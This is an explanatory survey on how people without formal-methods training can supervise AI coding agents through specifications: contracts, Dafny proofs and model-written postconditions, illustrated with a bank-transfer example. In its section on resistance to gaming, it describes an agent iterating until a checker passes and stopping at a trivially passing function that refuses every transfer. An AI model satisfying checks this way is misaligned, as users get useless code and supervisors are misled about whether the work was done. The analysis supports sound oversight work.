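# Specification formalisms for non-experts supervising coding agents

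## Supervising a coding agent through a specification

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises computer code with little human input. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and minutes or hours later the agent returns a new program or a change to an existing one. To decide whether to accept the result, someone can read the code, or they can write down what it must do, precisely enough for a machine to check. Such a statement is called a specification, and a formalism is a notation for writing specifications together with a method for checking code against them. Computer scientists have built formalisms for more than half a century, mostly for specialists in formal methods, the branch of computing that applies mathematical logic to programs. With coding agents, the question is whether people without that training can use formalisms too. Supervising an agent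 this way is a case of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that is too large or too difficult for a person to check directly.

### Why reading the code no longer suffices

In 2021, AI tools suggested a line or a small block of code at a time, and a programmer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), the human has since moved from author to supervisor, and sometimes to a mere consumer of code that nobody inspects.

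The obvious reason to supervise a coding agent through a specification is the volume of code it can produce. METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models are improving rapidly at the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure. As an agent's time horizon grows, a single request can produce more code for somebody to read.

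People also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so it doesn't directly measure how much code agents produce, and OpenAI's researchers are not typical users. But *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Users are also delegating larger tasks. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026.

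Supervision is important partly because agents cannot be relied on to finish tasks alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed 35% of tasks worth four to eight hours of human effort without anyone stepping in, up from 13% in March. The rest needed a person or failed. OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

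The code is also harder to read than it needs to be. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues compared agents' successful bug fixes with the reference fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects, and found that the agents' fixes were consistently longer. They tested models from late 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed. They also cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported gaining the most productivity from agents and struggling the most to review the output.

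### The intent gap

Even a careful reader of code can miss an error when the program runs without faults but does something its user did not want. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and illustrates it with a one-line request to remove duplicates from a list of integers.

A request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] has two reasonable readings. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri reports that a typical language model picks the first reading and returns a line of Python that keeps one copy of each element. Nothing in that line looks like a mistake, even if the user meant the second.

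When a specification leaves something out, a human colleague would probably ask about it or know the answer from the surrounding work. Agents can ask too, but Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral" in which the model starts building on unstated assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains further, and the next version contains new misunderstandings.

A specification settles the matter in advance. For the second reading, Lahiri gives a postcondition, a statement that must be true when the function finishes. In slightly expanded form it runs:

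```python
for x in result:
    assert numbers.count(x) == 1
for x in numbers:
    if numbers.count(x) == 1:
        assert x in result
```

In English, the postcondition means that everything in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and everything that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The answer [1, 2, 3, 4], which has the kind of error the author was thinking about, now fails because 2 occurs twice in the input. But [4, 3, 1, 1] passes despite two smaller errors, because neither assertion constrains order or forbids the result from repeating a number.

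Wang and colleagues define an agent's alignment with a task as the similarity between the specification the user intends and the one the agent has inferred. The intended specification exists only in the user's head, so Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Researchers have devised partial measures of specification quality, but at some point a person has to look at something and say whether it is what they meant.

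### The loop, step by step

Supervision through a specification runs in a loop. A person says what they want the code to do, usually in a sentence or two. The same person, a colleague with the right training, or an AI system turns this into a specification, and the agent writes the code. A checker, which is ordinary software and not a language model, compares the code with the specification. The person reads the result and accepts the code, sends the agent back to work, or realises that the specification was wrong and changes it.

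The checker's part is the most mechanical, though how much a passing result establishes varies a good deal between checkers. Lahiri separates three kinds of checking. Testing runs the code on only finitely many inputs. Runtime checks evaluate the specification each time the program runs in real use, so they catch a violation only when it occurs. A proof covers every possible input but requires a richer specification and more complex tools. All three compare the code with the specification, not directly with what the user intended, so wrong code can pass if the specification is also wrong.

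This approach depends on whoever writes the specification. In *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues report on a September 2025 meeting of specialists at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. They observe that tools commonly assume a specification already exists, and that the engineers who write specifications may have had little training in the notation. One talk at the meeting gave a reason for caution about having AI systems write them instead. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed gave human designers and several configurations of AI agents the same open-ended problem, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they lost track of context and committed to details too early. He called the results "specifictions" and concluded that agents could not reliably do this work without human oversight.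 The findings were preliminary, the systems are now more than a year old, and designing drones is a much vaguer task than specifying one function. But a specification for one function can also be grammatical and plausible yet wrong.

Wang and colleagues point out that when one AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, because the same misreading of the request can end up in both. The user must then check the tests as well as the code, so the tests don't reduce the user's effort. This argument is strongest for small functions. The postcondition for removing duplicates, for example, is longer than the code it governs, so reading it instead saves no time. The case for specifications rests on larger programs, where the user can read a few statements instead of a great deal of code. Lahiri claims that one well-chosen class invariant, a condition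 that holds throughout the life of a data structure, can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

Interpreting the result of a check also takes skill. A failed check often comes with a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of events that violates the specification, but this may not be enough to explain the failure. Alcino Cunha told the Dagstuhl meeting about a large study of students learning Alloy, a specification language whose checker draws counterexamples as diagrams. None of the hints in the study, including the diagrams, affected what the students retained, and only the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance. The result applies only partly to supervisors, because the students were repairing their own specifications, which is harder than judging whether an agent's program has misbehaved.

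### Who supervises, and what they have to do

A supervisor may have any of three jobs in this loop. Writing a specification means producing something like the assertions above from scratch. Reading one means checking assertions someone else wrote and noticing, for instance, that they permit [4, 3, 1, 1]. Judging concrete cases means answering questions such as "given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], is [1, 3, 4] right?" This last job requires no notation beyond the data itself, and it is the only one that users of TiCoder, a research tool Lahiri helped build, have to do. Judging cases alone gives less coverage, because each answer settles only one input and the correct behavior on other inputs must be inferred.

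The jobs are worth keeping separate because "non-expert" covers very different people. For supervision, it means anyone without training in formal methods, which includes most professional programmers. These programmers read code fluently and write ordinary tests, but have never written a loop invariant or used a prover. A second kind of non-expert is the domain expert who programs a little, such as an accountant who maintains spreadsheet macros or a biologist who writes scripts. This person may know exactly what a correct transfer between accounts looks like but be unable to follow the code that performs it. The third kind does not program at all and sees only what the software does.

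Domain experts and non-programmers are no longer a marginal group of coding-agent users. Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found the fastest growth outside software developers, its first audience. Wang and colleagues argue that unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, can suit non-technical users poorly, and they would rather show these users previews and summaries. They cite earlier studies in which experienced developers preferred to inspect the code in detail, while novices relied on plain-language explanations and what they could observe. A preview is a good way to check a web page, but it is much less useful for checking a rule about money that fails once in ten thousand transactions. For such rules, non-programmers need a specification in some form, even if somebody else writes it.

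### A transfer between accounts

A function that moves money is small enough to specify completely and has enough traps to tell the formalisms apart. Call it `transfer(from, to, amount)`. In plain English it must:

1. refuse an amount that is not positive or that exceeds the balance of the paying account;
2. move exactly that amount;
3. change no other account;
4. stay correct when two transfers run at once.

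Suppose the paying account holds 100 and the receiving account 50. A transfer of 30 leaves 70 and 80. A transfer of 130 must leave both balances unchanged, and so must a transfer of −30, which carelessly written code would process as a payment in the opposite direction.

The fourth requirement needs its own case. With the same balances, two transfers of 80 start at the same moment. Each reads a balance of 100, finds enough money, and writes 20 as the new balance. The receiving account gets 80 twice and ends at 210, so the total in the two accounts rises from 150 to 230. If the transfers ran one after the other, the same code would refuse the second, so no test that performs one transfer at a time can expose the fault.

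The list also has an intent gap because it does not mention a transfer from an account to itself. If the code reads both balances first, then writes the reduced one and then the increased one, a transfer of 30 turns a balance of 100 into 130. Perhaps the function should refuse such a request or do nothing, but only the owner of the accounts can decide.

### Three yardsticks

Expressiveness is the range of requirements that a formalism can state and its checker can test or prove. The transfer function's requirements need roughly increasing expressiveness. The rule about positive amounts concerns a single number, the rule about other accounts concerns data that the call does not name, and simultaneous transfers involve the order of events in two runs of the program.

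A formalism's cognitive demands are what a person must learn beforehand and what they must write, read or keep in mind each time they use it. These demands depend on the task. A notation that takes months to learn to write well may take an afternoon to learn to read, or may be nearly as hard to read as the code. Chechik and colleagues, who work in the field, call specification tools notorious for bad usability.

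Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for an agent to satisfy the check without doing what the user wanted. Suppose someone writes the second requirement as "whenever a transfer goes through, exactly the requested amount moves". A function that refuses every request satisfies this requirement. It also changes no other account, however many calls arrive at once. An agent can produce such a function without intending to deceive anyone. If it revises its code until the checker reports success, it will stop at the first version that passes, and a useless function may pass sooner than a correct one.

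These criteria conflict, because each clause that makes the specification harder to game also makes it take longer to read. For example, ruling out the function that always refuses takes another clause, which requires legitimate transfers to go through.

### From single tests to whole languages

Lahiri arranges specifications along a spectrum from partial to complete. A test is at the partial end and gives one input with its expected output, such as the transfer of 30 that leaves 70 and 80. Code contracts come next. They are general conditions in the program's own language, like the assertions about duplicates, and the program evaluates them as it runs. Logical contracts follow and are written in languages designed for proof, such as Dafny, F\* and Verus. A program verifier tries to show that the code meets its contract for every input, usually with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether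 a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be true.

Domain-specific languages, which are notations for one kind of problem, allow the most complete specifications, and a tool can generate the code from them. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system of AI agents that reads the prose standards for network protocols and writes descriptions of their data formats in a language called 3D. A verified compiler turns these descriptions into parsers in C or Rust, and the system has covered 20 standard formats. A person still has to check that the specification matches the prose standard, but not that the code matches the specification. Each language is limited to its own kind of problem, so one designed for data formats can't describe a bank transfer.

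Four formalisms between those ends are candidates for everyday supervision. A contract states a precondition the caller must meet, a postcondition the function must deliver, and invariants that always hold. A property-based test checks a general statement about a program, such as that no transfer changes the total of all balances, on many automatically generated inputs. A refinement type narrows an ordinary type with a logical condition, such as requiring the integer `amount` to be greater than zero. Lightweight formal methods apply formal modelling partially and automatically, for example by checking a small model of the transfer for every way the steps of two transfers can interleave.

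These formalisms do not all fit cleanly into the levels of Lahiri's spectrum. Contracts take up both middle levels, because a tool can check them during a run or prove them beforehand. A property-based test makes a general claim, as a contract does, but a pass covers only the inputs the tool generated. Refinement types belong near the logical contracts, since their checker works without running the program. A model of a design has no obvious place, because it describes how the transfer should work before any code exists, and the agent can still write code that departs from it.

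## Contracts checked while the program runs

The idea of writing checks into a program goes back to the first years of computing. Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues, presenting *Contracts in the Wild*, quoted Alan Turing's 1949 advice that a programmer should make "definite assertions which can be checked individually", to make the checker's task easier. Bertrand Meyer built a design method on such assertions in Eiffel, a language he conceived in 1985, according to *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues, 2025). The method, design by contract, treats a function as a supplier and the code that calls it as a client, and gives each duties.

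Researchers later added contracts to Java, C# and other languages. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (2023) notes "a broad consensus" on what a contract should look like, so someone who can read contracts in one language can probably follow them in another.

### When each part runs, and who is at fault

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) sets out the rules for checking contracts while a program runs. The program checks a function's precondition each time the function is called, and if the precondition is false, the caller is at fault. It checks the postcondition when the function finishes, and if the postcondition is false, the function's own code is wrong. Postconditions often compare the state after the call with the state before it, which Eiffel programmers refer to with the keyword `old`.

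An invariant belongs to a class, which is a bundle of data and the functions that work on it. The invariant must hold as soon as the program creates an object of the class, and before and after every call to one of the class's public functions. During a call, it may fail for a moment. Halfway through a transfer, for example, the money has left one account but not yet reached the other.

When an agent has written both the caller and the function, blame mostly identifies which piece the supervisor should send back. But the contract itself may be wrong. In *A Survey on Nonconformance Classification by Java/JML Developers*, developers examined contract violations in Java programs and named the cause of each. An error in the code was a frequent answer for every violation, although it was never the reference answer.

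Checks slow a program down, so programmers often switch them off. Java's `assert` statements do nothing unless someone enables them when the program starts, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that programmers may believe their contracts are active when they are not. Dietrich and colleagues report that the Elasticsearch project dropped a popular library of precondition checks, partly because of the overhead. A supervisor therefore has to know whether the checks will be on when the program runs, as well as what the contract requires, because a contract with its checks off catches no violations.

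### The transfer as a contract

Here is a contract for the transfer function in Python-like code (real Python reserves the word `from`). The agent's code is in `move_money`, and `balance` holds every account's balance.

```python
def invariant():
    assert all(b >= 0 for b in balance.values())

def transfer(from, to, amount):
    invariant()
    # precondition: the caller's duty
    assert from in balance and to in balance
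    assert from != to

    old = copy(balance)       # every balance before the call
    allowed = amount > 0 and amount <= old[from]

    accepted = move_money(from, to, amount)

    # postcondition: the function's duty
    assert accepted == allowed
    if accepted:
        assert balance[from] == old[from] - amount
        assert balance[to] == old[to] + amount
    else:
        assert balance == old
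    for account in old:
        if account != from and account != to:
            assert balance[account] == old[account]
    invariant()
    return accepted
```

The line `accepted == allowed` checks the first requirement. Code that accepts a transfer of 130 from an account holding 100 fails this check, and so does code that refuses every transfer. Making `amount > 0` a precondition would be shorter, but the caller would then be responsible for avoiding negative amounts, and with the checks off, the function could do anything with a transfer of −30. A supervisor reading the contract has to notice whether each condition is the responsibility of the caller or the function. The line `from != to` also forbids transfers from an account to itself, on the assumption that the owner of the accounts wants this.

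The two lines about the paying and receiving accounts state the second requirement almost word for word. The third requirement is awkward to check, because the contract has to copy every balance beforehand and compare them all afterwards. For a bank with a million accounts, that means about a million comparisons to check a change to two balances. Comparing only the total before and after would be shorter to read, but would miss code that also moves 10 between two other accounts. Even the full version passes code that moves the money correctly and also opens a new account with 1,000 in it, because the loop covers only accounts that existed before the call.

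The fourth requirement concerns two calls, but the contract describes only one. In the example of the two simultaneous transfers of 80 from an account holding 100, both calls copy the same old balances, so each assertion requires the receiving account to end at 130. The balance is 210 when the last check runs, so that assertion fails. The contract detects the fault only because the calls overlapped in that run.

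The contract can also raise a false alarm. Suppose two transfers of 30 arrive together, and the agent's code makes one wait for the other. Both calls copy the paying account's balance of 100 before any money moves. The transfers correctly reduce the balance to 40, but the second call's check requires 70, so it reports an error that does not exist.

The contract can miss faults in single transfers too. If `move_money` mishandles amounts above 10,000, the contract passes until somebody sends more than that. By then the code has written the wrong balances, so the program has to undo them or stop. Only a proof, the subject of the next section, covers amounts nobody has sent yet.

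### What programmers write

Estler and colleagues argue that "whoever can write Boolean expressions can also write contracts". A Boolean expression is one that is either true or false. Those who can write them include most professional programmers and many domain experts who program a little, but not people who don't program. Even so, few programmers write contracts like the transfer contract.

Estler and colleagues analysed 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java, chosen because they already used contracts. In two thirds of the projects, at least a third of the functions had a precondition or postcondition on average. Most conditions only checked that a value was not null (the marker for missing data). Almost no preconditions or postconditions covered every element of a collection. References to the old state appeared in up to 39% of postconditions in some Eiffel projects, in at most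 3% in the Java projects and in almost none in C#. The transfer contract needs both constructs, so even programmers who already use contracts seldom write the kind of conditions it requires.

Projects chosen without regard to contracts use them less. Dietrich and colleagues examined 176 popular Java projects in 2017 and found fewer contracts than they had expected. Ferreira and colleagues studied 2,390 Android apps, using a broad definition of contracts that included annotations and ordinary checks that throw an error. The latest versions of the apps had a median of 7 contracts and 334 functions. At least 81% of preconditions in the Java apps concerned null. The share was about 3% in apps written in Kotlin, a newer language, because its ordinary types already exclude null.

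Supporters of contracts attribute the low numbers to poor tools. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) cites a study by Patrice Chalin in which programmers who had a notation and a method for contracts included them naturally. The Eiffel figures fit this explanation, but people who choose Eiffel may already like contracts. Ferreira and colleagues also surveyed 16 practitioners, 15 of whom used contracts. Three complained about keeping contracts up to date as code changes, and two about the mental load of managing code and contracts together.

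Evidence that assertions reduce defects is mixed. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies of two Microsoft components and of 185 Apache projects that associated more assertions with fewer faults. They also cite a study of two industrial Java systems that found no relation. The Apache study found that more experienced developers write more assertions, so some of the benefit may come from the developers' experience.

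In the 21 projects that Estler and colleagues studied, programmers changed a function's code much more often than its contract. If that holds for agents, a person supervising an agent could read a contract once and rely on it through many rewrites of the code. But people wrote all of those projects, and an agent can rewrite a contract as easily as the code.

### Code Contracts and C++26

Contracts did not become common even with Microsoft's support. Microsoft Research built Spec#, a variant of C# with contracts. Dietrich and colleagues write that the project ended without reaching production despite considerable investment, although one of its ideas survived. In .NET 4.0, Microsoft introduced Code Contracts, a library for checking preconditions and postconditions while the program runs or beforehand. Microsoft left Code Contracts out of .NET 5, released in 2020, and later versions. It recommends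 nullable reference types instead, which let the compiler track values that may be null but replace only the most common kind of contract.

C++ is now adding contracts to the language itself, in the form of preconditions, postconditions and assertions. They are part of the 2026 version of the standard, C++26. The C++ standards committee finished its technical work on that version in March 2026, as Sutter (2026) reported in *C++26 is done!* That same month, in *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, Neațu (2026) pointed to unresolved design concerns and suggested reconsidering which release should include contracts.

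C++26 then became the first C++ standard to fail its international approval ballot. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that five national bodies raised concerns about contracts for the first time and voted against the standard because of them. In November the committee spent most of a six-day meeting on the objections. It voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to keep contracts, and is preparing the text for a second ballot.

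The main change in November, which is useful to supervisors, lets a programmer label a contract as always enforced. The program will then not continue past a violation of that contract, whatever the settings for other contracts. Without the label, a contract's effect can depend on settings that do not appear beside it in the code.

### Postconditions written by a model

If people seldom write strong contracts, a language model might write them instead. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The bugs involved 840 functions. For each function, the researchers gave GPT-4 and the open model StarChat the programmers' comments and some surrounding code. They asked each model for ten postconditions with the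 faulty function included and ten without it, which made 33,600 in total. They counted a postcondition as catching a bug if it passed all the tests on the repaired code and failed at least one on the faulty code.

The postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight. One was in a function that wraps text to a given width. The comment stated the maximum line length, but the code sometimes exceeded it. GPT-4 wrote a one-line assertion that no line may be longer than `width`. A person who programs a little could read that assertion and agree with it without understanding how the function handles indentation.

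The figure of one in eight combines results from both models and both kinds of prompt. The best single combination, GPT-4 with the faulty code in the prompt, caught 47 bugs, or 9%. GPT-4 without the faulty code caught 35. The experiment also discarded bad postconditions by checking them against the repaired code, which a supervisor would not have. In the best combination, about 27% of the postconditions did not compile, and another 34% compiled but failed on the repaired code. Switching them all on would have caused many false alarms.

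On a separate set of small Python problems, Endres and colleagues sorted 900 of GPT-4's postconditions by kind. The most common kind was a check on the type of the result, such as whether it was an integer, and nearly half of the postconditions contained one. These checks were also the weakest, catching on average 14% of the mistakes that another model made when it tried to solve the same problems. Human programmers, too, most often write the conditions that constrain the least. Assertions that part of the result equals some expression caught 82%, but only about one postcondition in six contained one.

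These models are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to what a current model can do. The comparison with older tools is still more useful. Daikon observes a running program and records conditions that always held. Across 101 bugs that other methods had caught, it produced three postconditions that separated faulty from repaired code. Two of the three were wrong because they described only the values in the tests. Daikon has no access to the programmers' intent, which the language models could read in the comments.

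### One invariant for many functions

Lahiri argues that class invariants can save a supervisor much of the reading that a separate contract for every function would require. In the transfer contract, `invariant()` is a single line, but it would also apply to deposits, withdrawals and any other function an agent later adds to the bank.

*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Z3, a widely used SMT solver. One of Z3's classes is a linked list in which each item points to the next and the previous one. The invariant is that going one step forward and one step back always returns to the same item. The function that inserts items checks this condition four times, before and after the call for each of the two lists involved. A reader who understands one of these checks can skip the other three.

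To generate such invariants automatically, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o read a C++ class and write both candidate invariants and small programs that exercise the class. If a candidate does not compile or fails when these programs run, their tool, ClassInvGen, gives the model up to three chances to repair it before discarding it. On nine textbook data structures, 77% of unfiltered candidates passed a separate set of tests, compared with all of the filtered ones. The invariants also exposed 118 of 1,057 deliberately damaged versions of the code that had passed their unit tests. One of these emptied a table but left its recorded size unchanged, so nothing looked wrong from outside until later.

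ClassInvGen infers invariants from the code and keeps those that agree with it, which is a problem if an agent's code has bugs. Sun and colleagues corrected the bugs they found in the data structures before they began. If an agent writes banking code that allows overdrafts by mistake, and one of the test programs overdraws an account, the filter will discard the invariant that balances are never negative. Somebody still has to supply that rule or notice that it is missing.

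Invariants also don't specify what each function should do. A transfer that pays the wrong person can still satisfy the invariant that every balance stays above zero. An invariant can remove repeated conditions from a contract, but the contract still needs the two lines for how much leaves one account and how much reaches the other.

Staats, Hong and colleagues noted in *Understanding User Understanding* that generated invariants can serve as checks only after someone has separated the correct ones from the incorrect. One of Z3's main authors did this for the 56 invariants that ClassInvGen proposed for the largest class in the study, about 1,600 lines long. He found 11 distinct invariants that were correct and useful, including the two that Z3's developers had written and Sun and colleagues had hidden from the model. Another 5 were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless,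 2 were wrong, and the rest were repeats. The developers' unit tests also rejected the 2 wrong ones, but no test could have separated the 11 useful invariants from the 16 useless ones.

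## Contracts proved for every input

A program verifier checks a contract without running the program. It treats `amount` as an unknown that could be any integer, so a successful proof covers every possible amount.

Agents that write proved code often work in Dafny or Verus. Dafny is a programming language from Microsoft Research with contracts built in. Once a proof succeeds, Dafny translates the program into a more common language, such as Java, C# or Go, to be run. Verus similarly proves contracts for code in Rust, a language popular for systems software. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes Verus code as ordinary Rust plus `requires` and `ensures` clauses.

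### The transfer in Dafny

The contract below covers the first three requirements for the transfer. Its comments mark which part a supervisor has to read and which part an agent can supply.

```dafny
class Bank {
  var balance: map<string, int>

  // SUPERVISOR READS
  ghost predicate Valid()
    reads this
  {
    forall a :: a in balance ==> balance[a] >= 0
  }

  method Transfer(from: string, to: string, amount: int)
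    returns (accepted: bool)
    requires Valid()
    requires from in balance && to in balance
    requires from != to
    modifies this
    ensures Valid()
    ensures balance.Keys == old(balance.Keys)
    ensures accepted <==> 0 < amount <= old(balance[from])
    ensures accepted ==> balance[from] == old(balance[from]) - amount
    ensures accepted ==> balance[to] == old(balance[to]) + amount
    ensures !accepted ==> balance == old(balance)
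    ensures forall a :: a in balance && a != from && a != to
                        ==> balance[a] == old(balance[a])

  // AGENT SUPPLIES
  {
    if amount <= 0 || amount > balance[from] { return false; }
    ghost var before := balance;
    balance := balance[from := balance[from] - amount];
    balance := balance[to := balance[to] + amount];
    assert balance[from] + balance[to] == before[from] + before[to];
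    return true;
  }
}
```

`requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. The arrow `==>` means "implies", and `<==>` means "exactly when". `forall a ::` is a quantifier, which makes a statement about every possible value of `a`. The last postcondition uses it to require that every account outside the transfer keep its old balance. Dafny proves this rule once and leaves it out of the program that runs, so the program doesn't have to copy and compare balances. The line about `balance.Keys`, the set of account names, also rules out adding a new account with 1,000 in it, a fault that the Python contract missed.

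The word `ghost` marks anything that exists only for the proof. The ghost variable `before` keeps the earlier balances, and the `assert` line uses it to state that the combined balance of the two accounts is unchanged. Dafny can probably prove a method this short without this help, but longer methods often need it. A supervisor can skip both lines, because Dafny rejects a program that contains a false assertion. (A later section covers the few constructs that switch the checking off.) `Valid` is a ghost too, but the supervisor has to read it, because the contract depends on its definition.

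This contract does not cover the fourth requirement. Dafny analyses a call as though nothing else could change the balances while it runs.

### From contract to formula

Dafny translates the code and its contract into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, which generates the proof obligations (*Re:Form*, 2025). The result is a verification condition, a logical formula whose validity implies that the code meets its contract (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, 2025). An SMT solver then tries to prove the formula.

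Take the postcondition that an accepted transfer removes exactly `amount` from the paying account. Variables in a formula cannot change over time, so the verifier gives each version of the balances its own name: `b0` before the call, `b1` after the first update and `b2` after the second. Slightly simplified, the condition is:

```
given   from != to
        0 < amount
        amount <= b0[from]
        b1 = b0, except that b1[from] = b0[from] - amount
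        b2 = b1, except that b2[to]   = b1[to] + amount
prove   b2[from] = b0[from] - amount
```

The line `from != to` comes from the precondition. The two lines about `amount` come from the `if` statement, which rejects all other amounts, and the last two given lines come from the updates. The solver searches for accounts, balances and an amount that make all the given lines true and the conclusion false. The second update changes only the account `to`, which differs from `from`, so `b2[from]` equals `b1[from]`, which equals `b0[from] - amount`. No such values exist, so the proof succeeds for every amount without testing any of them.

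Without the precondition `from != to`, the solver can pick the same account for both, with a balance of 100 and an amount of 30. The first update leaves 70 and the second restores 100, but the contract requires 70, so the proof fails. No code could satisfy the contract, because its next line requires the same account to hold 130. The failed proof exposes the question about self-transfers that the plain-English list left open.

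For a loop, somebody also has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts and after every pass, because the solver cannot step through an unknown number of repetitions. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, with the postcondition that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. The invariant is that after i passes, the sum so far is i(i + 1)/2.

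Dafny checks that the invariant is true at the start, when i and the sum are both 0. It then assumes the invariant holds for some i and checks that one more pass preserves it. Adding i + 1 to i(i + 1)/2 gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. When the loop stops, i equals n and the invariant becomes the postcondition. An agent can write the invariant unsupervised, because a wrong one only makes the proof fail.

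### When the proof fails

A proof can fail because the code is wrong, because the contract is wrong, or because the solver did not find a proof of something true. One Dafny user whom Mugnier and colleagues interviewed described a method, `applyDiscount`, that calculates a percentage of a number. Its preconditions required a non-negative number and a percentage between 0 and 100, and its postcondition required a non-negative result. The code was right, but Dafny could not prove the postcondition because the solver had not derived that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. An inexperienced user, guessing that the percentage was the problem, added an assertion about it. That did not help, but an assertion about the product did.

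Dafny can produce counterexamples for some failed proofs, but only one of the 14 people interviewed reported using them. That participant said it took experience to tell real counterexamples from ones caused by the solver's limited information.

Proofs that once succeeded can also fail later. One participant said that after a small change to the code "all the proofs would just stop working", and another spent a month restructuring code to deal with such failures. Quantifiers are a common cause, because the solver has to guess which of infinitely many values to substitute. An agent can spare its supervisor much of this work by trying one hint after another. If it gives up, a supervisor without training is unlikely to be able to tell from the error message whether the code, the contract or the solver is at fault.

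The `applyDiscount` example also suggests a way to review a contract. Its precondition requires the percentage to be below 100, but the postcondition holds without that requirement. An unnecessary precondition is often a sign of a missing postcondition, in this case that the result is no larger than the original number. The participant who supplied the example advised making the postcondition as tight as possible and then the precondition as permissive as possible. A domain expert who programs a little could probably learn to do this.

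### Who has used verifiers, and how they fared

Nearly all the people in the main studies of verifiers had formal training, so the results say little about novices.

Mugnier and colleagues interviewed their 14 Dafny users for about an hour each between September 2024 and March 2025. All had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines, and none was a complete novice. Ten used code reviews to look for errors. Participants generally did not read one another's proofs, since the machine had already checked them, and one said the specification got the most attention. Participants who came from formal methods also tended to focus on the specification during a review, but those who came from software engineering, and so were most like ordinary programmers, focused on the code that would run.

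Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Fourteen of the 30 were students, mostly doctoral, and 17 had helped develop the tools they used. Nineteen of the 29 said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and 15 found it hard to communicate with people outside the field. One interviewee remarked that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". The counts of 19 and 15 include only people who raised the subject in an open conversation, so they don't measure how many would have agreed if asked. Still, if people who build verifiers find specifications hard to read, newcomers are unlikely to find them easy. Interviewees commonly explained results to non-experts by showing them concrete examples and counterexamples.

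*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with seven master's students that tested whether AI assistance helps people write contracts and proofs. The students had six weeks of experience with Dafny. Each was given six Dafny tasks, such as specifying and proving a sorting method, with 15 minutes per task. They did three tasks by hand and three with a tool that uses language models to generate the missing contracts and invariants. Four students used the tool on one half of the tasks, and the other three students used it on the other half, which partly controlled for differences in student skill and task difficulty.

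The students succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with the tool and 42.1% without it, and their average time fell from 11.1 minutes to 6.2. (42.1% is not a possible success rate for all 21 manual tasks, so the calculation may leave some out.) Because the tool writes the answer, the higher success rate mostly reflects the models' ability. The task files also included tests that would pass only with a correct contract, so the students had help deciding whether a contract meant the right thing, which a supervisor usually has to decide unaided.

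Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, came closer to that job. They showed 14 C functions, each with five alternative specifications, to 17 master's and doctoral students who had all taken courses on the notation and its verifier. One specification for each function was a human-written reference, and AI tools had produced the other four. The students rated how well each specification captured what the function was meant to do, from 1 to 5. The human-written specifications averaged 3.95 and those from the researchers' own tool, SpecSyn, averaged 4.07, not a significant difference. Two of the other tools scored significantly lower, one of them only 1.62. But these ratings were opinions, and the study did not test whether the students would notice a subtly wrong specification. It also used only functions that every tool could specify, which were probably the easier ones.

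Few studies recruit people without regard to formal training. *Viverra* (2026) reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants saw a C program and answered a multiple-choice question about it, such as the order in which it prints certain items. The results suggest that assertions proved by a verifier can help people answer correctly and quickly. However, the researchers wrote each of the ten questions around one of the assertions, so anyone who could read that assertion already had most of the answer. The experiment therefore suggests that some untrained readers can use a single assertion, but it does not show that they can judge a whole contract.

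*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a more demanding test of readability, which has not yet been run. Readers would answer questions about specifications in two notations, including one question that the specification does not settle. Another specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory. GitHub Next says that users of its PDD Kit prototype need no background in formal methods, but none of these studies tests such a claim.

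### Proved code in industry

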